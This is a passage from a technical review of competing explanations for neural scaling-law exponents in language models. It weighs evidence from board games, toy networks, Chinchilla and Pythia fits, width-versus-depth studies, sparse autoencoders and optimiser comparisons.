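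Changes in training moved the exponents about as much as some of the changes in data did. For the runs in the table, Barkeshli and colleagues used maximal update parameterization, which scales initial weights and learning rates so that networks of different widths learn features at similar rates. When they trained two-layer transformers on the same web text with the standard scaling, larger batches and a context of 100 tokens instead of 50, α_N was 0.35 and α_D was 0.51. The results for random graphs depended on careful tuning of the learning rate, and almost all the exponents depended on which points were included in the fit. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that a perfect optimiser might remove the power law in model size, because small models often fail to learn solutions they have the capacity to represent.

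The data exponents also suggest that training is a bottleneck. Estimating the transition probabilities by counting would give an excess loss proportional to 1/D once every transition had occurred many times. The transformers improved more slowly than that, but faster than the one-third law predicts. This does not refute the softmax account, whose derivation needs a continuous range of gaps between the most likely outcomes, including near-ties. A random graph has no such range, because all neighbours are equally likely and all other nodes are impossible. Language bigrams do have a range, but their predictions are much flatter than those for text, with an estimated floor of 5.40 nats compared with 3.18. α_D falls from 0.55 for bigrams towards 1/3 for web text, as the predictions become more peaked. The softmax account would predict a change in this direction, but the standard deviations are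 too large for this to be strong evidence.

### Changing the frequencies in board games

Changing the Zipf exponent of English also changes the text in other ways. The exponent is easier to change in a board game, where frequencies depend on how the players choose their moves. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns games by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to pick out promising moves and estimate who will win, then improves on those picks by searching through possible continuations. Neumann and Gros had earlier found that playing strength grows as a power of the network's number of parameters.

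In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies of board positions followed Zipf's law with an exponent a between 0.8 and 1.0. The rules of the games explain most of this pattern. If every position allows b moves and the players choose at random, there are b^t positions after t moves, each with a frequency of b^(−t). A position's frequency is then roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Neumann and Gros confirmed that random play under the real rules gives a similar law.

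Neumann and Gros also found that the networks had the lowest error on the most frequent positions of Connect Four. These come early in the game and are the hardest to evaluate, judging by how long an exact solver takes. This is good evidence that frequency matters for learning, because if difficulty determined the order, the error would be highest on these positions. But the error rose smoothly with frequency rank, whereas the quantization model predicts a step between learned and unlearned quanta. Neumann and Gros think this is probably because positions are not independent quanta, and they say that quanta are as hard to identify in games as in language.

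Neumann and Gros changed the frequencies by varying the temperature, which controls how often the program plays a move other than its top-rated one. Lowering the temperature in test games made the tail of the frequency distribution steeper, and the scaling exponent for playing strength changed as well. A change in the quality of play probably didn't cause this, because the probability of choosing the best moves began to fall only at temperatures above 0.5, while the frequency exponent changed only below 0.5. They conclude that the frequencies caused the change in the scaling exponent.

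This comes closer than the graph experiments to varying a alone, and the exponent did respond. It is still indirect evidence about test loss in language models:

- The measured quantity was playing strength, which depends on the loss in a complicated way.
- The relation between the two exponents was curved, while the quantization model predicts a straight line.
- The networks were the same throughout, so the test changed how much each error mattered, not what the networks had learned.
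- At temperatures below 0.05, a few often-repeated positions accounted for 75 to 90% of all those visited, so the tail exponent described only a small part of play.

The stored-features account predicts no power law at the original exponents of 0.8 to 1.0, which is the same problem it has with token frequencies.

In Oware and Checkers, strength rose with network size and then fell. Pieces leave the board in both games, so a few end positions occur unusually often. Large Oware networks became better at these positions but worse at openings, which they had learned earlier in training and then partly forgotten. The quantization model does not account for this, since it predicts that a larger network adds rare quanta without losing frequent ones. Neumann and Gros suggest that the cause may be specific to self-play, where the correct value of an opening position keeps shifting as the players improve.

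### Early and late training

Liu and Gore suggest that data-dependent and fixed exponents could both be right, at different stages of training. Early on, a language model's predictions are fairly flat, the softmax is close to linear, and the exponent depends on the data. The data exponents of 0.14 and 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted from text statistics would belong to this stage. Later, the predictions become peaked, and the loss falls with an exponent of about 1/3 regardless of the text.

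*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) provides new evidence for the later stage. One doubt about the softmax account was that next-token probabilities may not be peaked enough to sustain the one-third law for long. But transformers also use a softmax inside attention, to decide which earlier tokens to use. Liu and colleagues built a toy network with one softmax that chooses among 8 internal transformations and another that chooses among 128 outputs. The loss followed the one-third law if either softmax had to learn peaked probabilities. When only the internal one did, the output layer converged first, and the loss entered the one-third stage at about that time.

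Liu and colleagues found that in the Pythia language models, the logits of some attention heads grew with an exponent close to 1/3 late in training, while the output layer's logits did not. This makes the mechanism more plausible for language models, since attention in the later layers was more peaked than the output probabilities. The finding does not show that a data-dependent stage came first.

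The Chinchilla data exponents seem to fit the proposal. The published 0.28 and the corrected 0.37 lie on either side of 1/3, and both are well above 0.19. But the 0.28 came from a faulty fit, so it should not count as separate support. The corrected exponent may differ between model sizes. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla losses separately for each size, they got data exponents of roughly 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41 after removing two extreme outliers. These fits have many more free constants than the joint formula, so some of the variation could be noise.

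A more basic problem is that the early exponents describe the total loss, while the late ones describe the reducible loss. For a model with unlimited parameters, the corrected Chinchilla formula gives the total loss a slope of 0.19 at about 0.2 billion tokens, 0.14 at about 0.9 billion and 0.07 at 10 billion. A single exponent of 0.37 and a floor on the loss can therefore produce the values attributed to an early stage. The training texts differ, so this calculation doesn't prove that the floor explains the whole gap, but it leaves much less reason to propose two stages.

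The proposal also has trouble explaining the order of the stages. Suppose that one part of the loss falls as D^(−0.15) because the data reveal only short contexts, and another falls as D^(−1/3) because training is unfinished. The second part shrinks faster, so the first would eventually dominate, and the combined exponent would fall towards 0.15 instead of rising to 1/3. For the exponent to rise, the first part would have to vanish or start falling faster. It might fall faster if the statistics of text change at longer distances. Correlations in WikiText do change beyond about 32 tokens, but nobody has shown that this would bring the exponent close to 1/3.

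An early stage should be visible in the Chinchilla runs with the least data. Liu and Gore left those runs out of their fit because the points clearly did not follow the late law, and they did not report the slope of those points. A stronger test would be to train on two datasets with different predicted exponents, such as TinyStories and WikiText, and estimate the loss floor for each. If the proposal is right, the two reducible-loss curves should start with different slopes, and both slopes should end near 1/3.

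## What measurements on language models show

Experiments with toy networks and artificial data can show that a mechanism produces a power law, but not that language models lose accuracy because of it. Much of the evidence on the capacity explanations in language models comes from Liu and colleagues, who measured OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

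### Overlaps in the output matrix

If tokens are the features, the number of features n is the vocabulary size, and the feature directions W_i are the rows of the output matrix, which turns the final hidden vector into a score for each token. Liu and colleagues scaled each row to length 1 and computed the overlap of every pair. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, as the theory of strong superposition predicts, but the points were so noisy that the researchers did not fit a line to them.

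Liu and colleagues also checked the lengths of the rows, because a toy network that drops a feature shrinks that feature's row to zero. In the language models, every row had a nonzero length. Since there are far more tokens than dimensions, they concluded that the models are in strong superposition.

The length test works less well on language models than on the toy network. In the toy network, a row of zeros gives an output near zero, which is correct for a rare feature on almost every input. In a language model, a row of zeros gives the token a score of zero in every context, and the softmax turns that score into a positive probability. The model therefore needs a nonzero row just to make a rare token unlikely. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a reason the softmax may favour superposition. A nonzero row shows that a token has a direction, but not that the model can predict when the token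 will come next.

The overlaps are even less informative, because random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,000, random rows have a mean of 0.00100, and the lowest possible mean is 0.00098. Training can hardly lower the mean, but it could raise it to 2/m, for example, if the rows spread evenly over only half of the dimensions. The measurement therefore shows that wider models use their extra dimensions for the output rows. The interference account requires this, but it would be expected under almost any other account too.

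### The loss as a function of width

Liu and colleagues then evaluated the models on four text collections and fitted

L = C / m^(α_m) + constant.

The fit used the same C and α_m for all the models and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text. These constants absorb the entropy of the text and any other loss that is the same for every model in a family. The fitted width exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. Liu and colleagues also converted the Chinchilla parameter exponent to a width exponent and got 0.88 ± 0.06.

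Both values are close to 1, but neither isolates the effect of width, because the wider models in these families are usually also deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that developers choose shapes close to the best one for each model size, so the losses due to width and depth should be similar and fall together.

A good argument supports this reply. If the two losses are power laws and every model has the best shape for its number of parameters, then trading a little width for depth does not change the combined loss. This keeps the two losses in a fixed ratio whatever their exponents, so the combined loss falls with width at the same rate as the width term alone. But the argument works only if the shapes really are the best ones, and it cannot show what causes the width term.

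### The size of the token effect

The interference account also implies a size for the loss, which one can compare with the fits. Suppose, in Liu and colleagues' idealised case of a hidden vector that points exactly at the correct token, that all rows have length w, that the linear effects of the overlaps cancel and that the mean squared overlap is 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on width is then about

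[q / (1 + q)] × w² / (2m), where q = n e^(−w).

Longer rows increase the effect of each overlap, which scales with w², but reduce q, the probability of the wrong tokens. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the product w²q is largest at a row length of about 9.5, which gives a maximum width-dependent loss of about 36/m.

When Liu and Gore fitted the loss with a separate term for depth, the loss due to width m was 381/m for the Chinchilla models and 539/m for Pythia. At a width of 1,000, that is 0.4 to 0.5 nats, about ten times as much as overlaps between output tokens would add (less than 0.04 nats).

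The estimate is rough because real hidden vectors do not point exactly at one token, and the overlaps in some models may be well above 1/m. Interference could also arise between more abstract features in earlier layers, which outnumber the tokens by an unknown factor. But in that case, most of the loss would come from features that nobody has measured, and the overlaps in the output matrix would be only an analogy for the overlaps between those features.

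Shi and colleagues reached a similar judgement in their September 2026 survey, accepting the measurements as support for one interpretation of the output matrix but writing that "they do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network." They propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the statistics of the features change. Before the survey, Liu and Gore had described their claim of fixed exponents as a hypothesis that needs more verification. They thought the evidence made it plausible, and noted that theories based on power laws in the data also lack an established connection to the training of real language models.

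### Other mechanisms with an exponent of 1

Averaging over neurons that perform the same task also gives a width exponent of 1, without superposition. According to Liu and colleagues, the resource model that Song, Liu, Tegmark and Gore proposed in 2024 is based on such averaging. The variance-limited regime described by Bahri and colleagues gives the same exponent.

Liu and colleagues reply that both mechanisms apply to networks with spare capacity, whereas language models have far more features than dimensions and more text than they can fit.

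The reply is convincing for the variance-limited regime, because the size of the training sets is known. It is less convincing against averaging in general, because a model can lack the capacity for rare features and still use many neurons for the same common one. Interference and averaging could therefore both contribute to the loss, and the overlaps between output rows would look the same whether or not averaging contributed.

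Varying the number of features active at once might help to distinguish the feature-capacity explanation from simple averaging over neurons. In the toy networks, interference grows when more features are active, even if their relative frequencies and the width stay the same. Simple averaging gives no reason to expect this. The effect is easy to test with artificial data but hard to test with text, because nobody can count the features active in text.

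### Averaging across layers

Much of the evidence on width depends on how depth affects the loss. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compared three ways in which a language model might use its layers. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the hidden vector instead of replacing it, so many layers can contribute to the same result:

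- In compositional assembly, later layers build more abstract features out of simpler ones.
- In procedural assembly, the layers are small steps along a smooth path from input to output.
- In ensemble averaging, many layers attempt the same correction, and their errors partly cancel.

Ensemble averaging predicts a loss proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. If each layer supplies 1/ℓ of the correction, with an independent error of the same order, the total error is about √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. For small errors, the loss is proportional to the square of the total error, so it falls as 1/ℓ.

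If the path is smooth, the loss should fall faster once training is complete. Approximating the path with ℓ straight steps causes an error proportional to 1/ℓ² at each step. If these errors are independent, the total error is proportional to √ℓ × 1/ℓ² = ℓ^(−3/2), and the loss falls as ℓ^(−3). If they all point the same way, the loss falls as ℓ^(−2).

Liu and colleagues confirmed the exponents of 1 and 3 in small residual networks. They trained students with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a teacher with 128 layers. When every layer of the teacher had the same weights, which makes its path smooth, the depth exponent rose to nearly 3 by the end of training. When each layer had independent weights, the exponent stayed close to 1.

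To find out which case resembles language, they measured how far each layer turns the hidden vector in Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the first and last layers turned it by almost a right angle, and the middle layers turned it by much smaller angles that were similar to one another. This pattern held for 99.6% of the tokens. The other tokens, mostly the first ones in documents, hardly changed in the middle layers. In deeper models, the average turn per middle layer was smaller, roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ. If the added layers mainly handled new levels of abstraction, the early layers of a deep and a shallow model should instead behave alike.

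Successive updates were only weakly correlated, which counts against a smooth path. Layers with nearly perpendicular updates could still be doing the same job, because a small shared part is enough. Suppose that 24 updates have length 1 and every pair has an overlap of 0.1. The squared length of their sum is 79.2, of which 57.6 comes from the shared part and 21.6 from the independent parts. The shared part dominates because it adds up across layers while the rest partly cancels. However, the published comparison covers only neighbouring layers, and averaging requires distant layers to share the same part as well.

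Unfinished training is another possible source of the 1/ℓ law. Students of a smooth teacher also had an exponent of about 1 when the teacher's outputs were sharply peaked, but these students had not finished learning, and their exponents were still rising. Liu and colleagues set this explanation aside because their depth law is meant to describe the loss after training has converged. But language models also have to learn peaked outputs, and developers usually stop training while the loss is still falling. The measured law could therefore reflect how depth affects the speed of learning, rather than a limit that depth places on the final loss.

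The claim that layers are similar still allows them to do different things. When Liu and colleagues traced how Pythia-12B completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", they found an earlier group of layers that retrieves facts about the Space Needle and a later group that extracts the city. They suggest that averaging happens within such groups, and that extra depth mostly makes the groups larger. They do not explain why training produces similar layers. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, a 2026 follow-up, starts from that question. It also cites earlier work on transformers with linear attention in which the depth exponent does depend on a power law in the data.

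If layers do average out their errors, averaging is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the effect of width. Liu and colleagues argued that language models have too little capacity for many neurons to repeat the same task, yet the depth results suggest that many layers do repeat the same task. Both can be true if a model lacks room for features but has more processing steps than it needs, though that would require separate evidence.

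### Separate terms for width and depth

The combined formula that Liu and Gore proposed in June 2026 gives each limit its own term:

L = c_τ / τ^(1/3) + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ + L₀.

The terms stand for unfinished training, limited width, limited depth and the unpredictability of text, and τ is again dynamic time. Liu and Gore leave out any interactions between the terms because they expect these to be small for large, well-trained models.

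Liu and Gore fitted the formula to Pythia in two stages. For each of the eight models, they used the losses at up to 13 checkpoints to estimate c_τ and the loss that the model would reach with unlimited training. They then modeled these estimated losses as a function of width and depth, using only the six largest models, so they fitted three constants (c_m, c_ℓ and L₀) to six values. They call the evidence on width and depth less conclusive than the evidence on training time.

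The Chinchilla data are much richer. Liu and Gore replaced dynamic time with the number of training tokens and fitted 235 of the 245 reconstructed losses, leaving out the ten runs with the least data. With all exponents fixed, they found a c_m of 381 ± 8, a c_ℓ of 2.98 ± 0.21 and a floor of 1.785 nats. In this fit, limited width adds 0.60 nats to the loss of the 10-layer model with a width of 640, and limited depth adds 0.30. For the 40-layer model with a width of 3,584, they add 0.11 and 0.07. Limited width contributes more to the loss than limited depth in both models, but the contribution from depth is also substantial.

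Fits that leave the exponents free are a better test of the theory:

| Losses used | Width exponent α_m | Depth exponent |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia | 0.91 ± 0.04 | not separated |
| Chinchilla, converted from α_N | 0.88 ± 0.06 | not separated |
| Chinchilla, about 200 points | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 |
| Chinchilla, 235 points | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer, 324 points, converted from α_N | 0.90 ± 0.03 | not separated |

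The fit to about 200 points comes from the depth study by Liu and colleagues, and the fits to 235 and 324 points come from Liu and Gore. Three of the five rows use losses from the same Chinchilla runs, so they are not independent confirmations. The estimates also depend on the choice of points and method. The two fits with a depth exponent give data exponents of 0.30 and 0.34, each with a stated error of only 0.01.

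The depth exponents are uncertain, but they are consistent with 1 and far from 3, which is evidence against fully trained layers that follow a smooth path with independent errors. The width exponents are all slightly below 1. The combined formula can produce width exponents below 1 even if both true exponents are 1, when depth grows more slowly than width. Between the two Chinchilla shapes above, the sum of the width and depth terms falls with an apparent width exponent of 0.93. This effect does not explain the width exponent of 0.87, two standard errors below 1, in the fit that separates depth.

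It also does not explain the Farseer result, because the width and depth of those models grow in exact proportion. For the same reason, the effects of width and depth cannot be separated using their losses. The good fit to 324 Farseer losses therefore supports a parameter exponent close to 1/3, but is not evidence for or against feature capacity.

### Models of equal size and different shapes

Comparing models with the same number of parameters but different shapes makes it easier to separate the effects of width and depth. Kaplan and colleagues trained one such pair, a wide 6-layer model and a narrower 48-layer model, and their losses were within 3% of each other. With the Chinchilla constants, the combined formula gives them size-related losses of 0.59 and 0.30 nats, a difference of 0.29. But the measured losses were below 3 nats, so they differed by less than 0.09.

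The formula thus overstates the penalty for a shallow network by at least a factor of three, and the error would be larger with the Pythia constants. Kaplan's text and tokenizer were different, and the formula is only supposed to hold for deep networks, which may exclude one with 6 layers. Still, this comparison tests the formula over a much wider range of shapes than the model families used to fit it.

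Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained transformers in 152 configurations at twelve sizes, from 300,000 to 50 million parameters. They adjusted the inner layers so that models of different shapes had the same size. The best depth rose from 6 layers at the smallest size to 20 at 10 million parameters and 40 at 50 million. In a fit to all the losses, the preferred depth grew as N^0.46 and the width only as N^0.27, where N is the number of parameters.

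The combined formula predicts that depth and width should both grow as N^(1/3). A sum of two power laws could still match the fitted trend if the depth exponent were about 0.59 times the width exponent, for example 0.59 and 1. That is about two standard errors below both estimates for Chinchilla. But the trend is uncertain, because the best depths at the smallest and largest sizes imply growth as N^0.37, which is much closer to the predicted 1/3.

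Sun and colleagues say that their exponents do not identify separate losses for representation and processing. A scaling model with separable effects of depth and width predicted the losses of held-out network sizes almost as well as their preferred scaling model, and was better at picking the best network shape. Their networks also had unusually small attention heads, with only four dimensions, and the amount of training data grew with network size.

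Their results still help test the idea that tokens are the features. The models process text one byte at a time, so their vocabulary has only 256 entries. In the standard design, a model with 50 million parameters and 40 layers has a width of about 320, which is enough to give every entry its own perpendicular direction. Overlaps between output tokens therefore need not cause any loss, yet the fitted trend still favours wider networks at this size. The added width must help in some other way, through more abstract features or larger weight matrices.

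Sun and colleagues also tried to measure overlap in the whole network, not just its output matrix. They calculated how strongly the output responds to small changes in each part of the input and how similar these responses are, then combined both into a single number, F. At every size from 10 million parameters up, models with a lower F had a lower loss than others of the same size, with correlations of at least 0.95. The correlation was slightly negative at 1 and 1.6 million parameters.

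This is closer to the evidence the interference account needs, because it links a property of the trained network to the loss while holding size constant. But F increases when responses overlap more and also when they are stronger. Across the best shapes at each size, parameter count also predicted the loss better than F did. Sun and colleagues interpret F as a sign of amplified errors, but they could derive this link only for linear regression.

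In 2025, McLeish and colleagues released Gemstones, a suite of language models that also vary in width and depth. According to Sun and colleagues, the suite shows that recommendations derived from fitted scaling laws depend on architectural and training choices. The best shape for one set of models may therefore reflect how researchers trained them as much as a general disadvantage of limited width.

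### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

None of these fits measures the number of features. The most common tool for finding features in a trained model is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, is a candidate feature, so a large enough dictionary might suggest how many features the model has.

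However, the researcher chooses the number of latents. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one feature of the model into several latents. They also cite work in which autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several of these tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the latents are the features the model uses.

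Another way to estimate the number of features would be to enlarge the dictionary and measure how fast the reconstruction error falls. If each latent captured one feature, most frequent first, the error would again be the tail sum, and its slope would give the frequency exponent a. The method fails if some features vary continuously and lie along a curve or surface (a feature manifold) instead of a single direction.

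Time of day, for example, might be represented as a position on a circle. If only one latent is active at a time, ten evenly spaced latents leave 3.2% of the feature's squared strength unexplained, and twenty leave 0.8%. If the feature is present in 1% of inputs, each of the ten extra latents reduces the error by as much as storing a separate feature of the same strength that occurs once in about 40,000 inputs. An autoencoder would therefore reduce its error more by dividing the circle more finely than by storing equally strong features that are rarer than that.

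For manifolds with more dimensions, the problem can persist at every dictionary size. With k latents spread over a d-dimensional manifold, the squared error falls as k^(−2/d), so the benefit of one more latent falls as k^(−(1+2/d)). The benefit of storing the feature with rank i falls as i^(−a). The best dictionary makes the two equal, which gives

i ∝ k^((1+2/d)/a).

With d = 8 and a = 1.5, the number of separate features found grows only as the 0.83 power of the number of latents on the manifold. A dictionary a thousand times as large would contain only about 300 times as many separate features. The dictionary's error would still fall as a smooth power law, but the slope would depend mostly on the shape of the manifold. As the dictionary grew, the number of latents would overstate the number of features by a larger factor, and many rare features could still be missing.

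### Neurons that recur across models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted individual neurons that recur in independently trained models, rather than using learned dictionaries. They gave two models of similar size the same 10 million tokens of text and recorded the activity of every neuron in the layers that process each position separately. Two neurons, one from each model, counted as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. They call these matched neurons Rosetta Neurons.

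The study used the same four families as the measurements of width, with models from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with 50 times as many neurons therefore has 7 to 15 times as many matched ones, but they make up a smaller share of the total. Vision models gave similar exponents. Untrained networks had very few matches and no trend with size, so having more neurons to choose from does not fully explain the growth.

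The matched neurons also responded to a narrower range of inputs in larger models and specialised more in areas such as code and mathematics. The other neurons remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this by a competition for limited capacity, in which the most important features get their own neurons and the others share. This resembles the division of dimensions in the quadratic toy model of Scherlis and colleagues, and it suggests that the same language model can keep some features completely separate and hold others in superposition.

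Larger models have more of these neurons, which is the most direct sign so far that they represent more features cleanly. This fits less well with the simplest interference account, in which all networks represent the same features and width reduces the interference between them. Under that account, the whole population should become cleaner, not just part of it. But neurons are not the same as directions in the hidden vector, and a feature spread over many neurons can become easier to read without any single neuron becoming more selective.

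Dravid and colleagues' model does not settle which capacity explanation is right, because they assume in it that networks of every size represent more features than they have neurons, and that the importance of features falls as a power law. They also did not test whether the additional matched neurons cause the fall in loss. A test could compare models of the same size and training with different numbers of matched neurons, or disable equal numbers of matched and unmatched neurons and measure how much each group affects the loss.

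## What each account predicts for larger models

Developers fit curves to the losses of small models to predict how well a much larger one will do. These predictions depend on the exponent staying the same. Liu and Gore proposed in June 2026 that it does, and that better data or architectures change only the coefficients. If the exponent instead comes from feature frequencies or the statistics of text, a change in the data can change the exponent, and therefore how much every later increase in scale helps.

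### The best shape for a given size

Liu and Gore's combined formula has one term for width, c_m/m, and one for depth, c_ℓ/ℓ. With N ≈ 12m²ℓ held fixed, a wider network must have fewer layers, and the loss due to size is

c_m/m + 12 c_ℓ m²/N.

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives m³ = c_m N / (24 c_ℓ). The best width therefore grows as N^(1/3), and so does the best depth. Their ratio is

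m/ℓ = c_m / (2c_ℓ).

At this ratio the width term is twice the depth term, and both fall as N^(−1/3), which gives a parameter exponent α_N of 1/3.

The fitted Chinchilla constants give a best width-to-depth ratio of about 64, and the Pythia constants give about 37. In the Chinchilla table of shapes, the 10-layer model with a width of 640 has a ratio of 64, and the 40-layer model with a width of 3,584 has a ratio of 90. Loss also changes little over a wide range of ratios. Liu and Gore estimate that any ratio from about 20 to 180 adds less than 5% to the reducible loss of a compute-optimal model, though their formula gives about 7% at both ends of that range.

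The results of two studies of model shape conflict with the proportional rule, in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues found that the best depth grew faster than the best width in byte-level models, although they did not match compute across shapes. *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) compared 30 transformers with 17 million to 7 billion parameters and found that the best width grew as compute^0.34 and the best depth only as compute^0.12. Its 64-layer model with 6.4 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model with 6.9 billion. With the Chinchilla constants, the combined formula predicts almost the same loss for both models.

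Fahim and Karim also report that beyond a certain depth, adding layers raises the loss. Limited capacity cannot explain this, because the extra layers in a deeper network of the same width could pass their input through unchanged. A more likely cause is that deep networks are hard to train, which may also account for part of the 0.12 nats.

The best ratio of depth to width could also depend on the data. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, solved a simplified transformer that infers a linear rule from examples in its context. Each layer acts like one step of gradient descent on those examples. If the inputs vary in the same way in every context, the network can learn to correct for this in advance, and with long contexts one layer is enough. If the pattern of variation is rotated at random from one context to the next, no fixed correction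 works and more layers help. When the eigenvalues of the input covariance fall as i^(−q), the width exponent is q times the depth exponent, so the best depth grows as m^q, where m is the width. Width and depth should therefore grow in proportion only if q is 1. The model uses linear attention and performs only regression, so its results don't determine q for language.

### Loss as a function of compute

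Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, so compute is C ≈ 6ND. At the best shape, Liu and Gore's formula for the reducible loss becomes

c_D / D^(1/3) + c_N / N^(1/3).

The product of these two terms depends only on ND, so it is the same however a developer divides a given amount of compute. Two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. N and D should therefore both grow as the square root of C, which gives

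reducible loss ∝ C^(−1/6).

Half of this loss comes from limited data, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth, a ratio of 3:2:1.

The best number of tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_N)³, and cubing magnifies small errors in the ratio. Liu and Gore get 36 when they fit the Chinchilla losses with separate terms for width and depth. The constants from their simpler fit to the same losses imply 24.

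When Liu and Gore grouped the Chinchilla runs by compute, the best model size grew as the 0.51 power of compute, close to the predicted 0.5. The losses at those sizes also lay close to a curve with an exponent of 1/6. Liu and Gore fixed that exponent in advance, though, so the fit does not rule out similar values, such as the compute exponent of 0.18 in the refitted Chinchilla law.

| Resource and assumption | Exponent | Reducible loss left after a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve it |
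|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, fixed exponents | 1/6 | 68% | 64 times |
| Compute, refitted Chinchilla law | 0.18 | 66% | 49 times |
| Data, fixed exponents | 1/3 | 46% | 8 times |
| Data, language statistics | 0.17 | 68% | 59 times |

The rows for data assume that nothing else limits the model. The rows for compute assume the best division between parameters and tokens.

For the compute used to train Chinchilla, about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, Liu and Gore's constants give a reducible loss of 0.175 nats above a floor of 1.785. Ten times the compute would remove 0.056 nats, or about 3% of the total loss. Recent fits to the same runs put the floor anywhere from 1.76 to 1.82, a spread as large as that gain, so it would be hard to tell how much reducible loss was left even if everyone agreed on the exponent.

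### If the data exponent depends on the text

The table's data exponent of 0.17 lies between the values that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted from text statistics, 0.14 for WikiText and 0.19 for TinyStories. With this data exponent and a parameter exponent of 1/3, the compute exponent would be only 0.11, so halving the reducible loss would take about 470 times the compute instead of 64 times. The best number of tokens per parameter would also change, roughly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute.

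The two views are probably closer than they look from these numbers, because Cagnetta and colleagues tested their prediction on the total loss. An exponent of 0.17 for the total loss is compatible with a higher exponent for the reducible loss.

The accounts differ more clearly on what happens when developers run out of new text. Liu and Gore expect further passes over a large and varied dataset to keep lowering the loss. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, repeating the same text does not make the effect of distant tokens easier to distinguish from chance, so it should not extend the usable context.

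### Where the power laws end

The 1/m law holds only while the number of features, n, is much larger than the width, m. The smallest possible mean squared overlap is proportional to (n − m)/m, so its local exponent is n/(n − m), which is 1.1 when the width is a tenth of the number of features and 2 when it is half. The loss from interference would therefore fall faster than 1/m as the width approached n, and would vanish at m = n. If the features are tokens and there are 50,000 of them, this faster fall should be noticeable at widths above about 5,000. If most of the interference is between more abstract features, it could appear only at widths far larger than models can reach.

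Under separate storage, the loss also drops below the power law as the network runs out of features to add. In the spectral model of Maloney and colleagues, the loss instead levels off once parameters or data exceed the number of directions in the data. The direction of a bend could help distinguish the accounts, but a wrong estimate of the loss floor can also produce a bend in either direction.

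Cagnetta and colleagues expect their law to fail when the usable context reaches the longest context the model can process. The usable context in their experiments was roughly 30 tokens. With the exponent measured on TinyStories, extending it to 100,000 tokens would take about 1.6 million times as much data. On WikiText, the exponent could change much sooner because the correlations change beyond 32 tokens.

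Depth is another possible limit. In their 2025 paper on superposition, Liu and colleagues observed that models from about 70 billion to 700 billion parameters seemed to grow mainly by adding layers, so they expected the effect of depth to become important above 70 billion. The later combined formula has no such threshold, because at the best shape the width and depth terms stay in a 2:1 ratio at every model size. It does imply that growing in depth alone would be inefficient. Starting from the best shape, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the size-dependent loss to 70% of its original value if the model only gains layers, 54% if it only gains width, and 46% if both grow together.

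### Attempts to improve the scaling

Liu and colleagues suggest that training methods that encourage superposition could let smaller models match larger ones. One candidate is nGPT, a transformer that keeps its hidden vectors and the rows of its weight matrices at length 1, much as negative weight decay did in their toy networks. They cite reports that nGPT trains faster and performs better, but they did not test whether superposition was the reason. Another candidate is reducing ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the rows. The overlaps between output tokens leave little room for improvement, because random directions already bring their mean close to the minimum. Any large gain would have to come from other features or from faster training.

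*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports a test of a related idea, training the length and direction of weight vectors separately. It compares AdamW, the standard form of Adam with weight decay, with Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales the update to a whole weight matrix at once. Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with 1.55 times less compute, and a version with separate lengths and directions did so with 2.01 times less. All three curves had nearly the same slope, about 0.05. This supports the view that such changes affect the coefficient, although the fit had no floor, and including one makes different slopes harder to tell apart.

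Other results for Muon are less consistent. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one study in which Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the compute at large scale, and another in which Muon's advantage shrank to a factor of about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. A constant advantage would leave the exponent unchanged, but a shrinking one would mean AdamW had the steeper curve.

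*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports separate fits for AdamW, with a parameter exponent of 0.156 and a data exponent of 0.280, and for Muon, with a parameter exponent of 0.186 and a data exponent of 0.207. The fitted laws predict that Muon will do worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but with 20 tokens per parameter the predicted gap is only about 0.002 nats, smaller than the typical error of either fit. The fits also have different loss floors, 1.73 and 1.81 nats, even though the unpredictability of text cannot depend on the optimiser. This difference probably affected the fitted exponents, so they are weak evidence against the two optimisers sharing the same exponents, and against a parameter exponent of 1/3.

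*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) gives all optimisers the same exponents and loss floor, and gives each optimiser two factors of its own that describe how efficiently it uses parameters and data. Sharing the exponents and floor makes the fits more stable, but it assumes that the exponents are fixed, which is what Liu and Gore want to establish.

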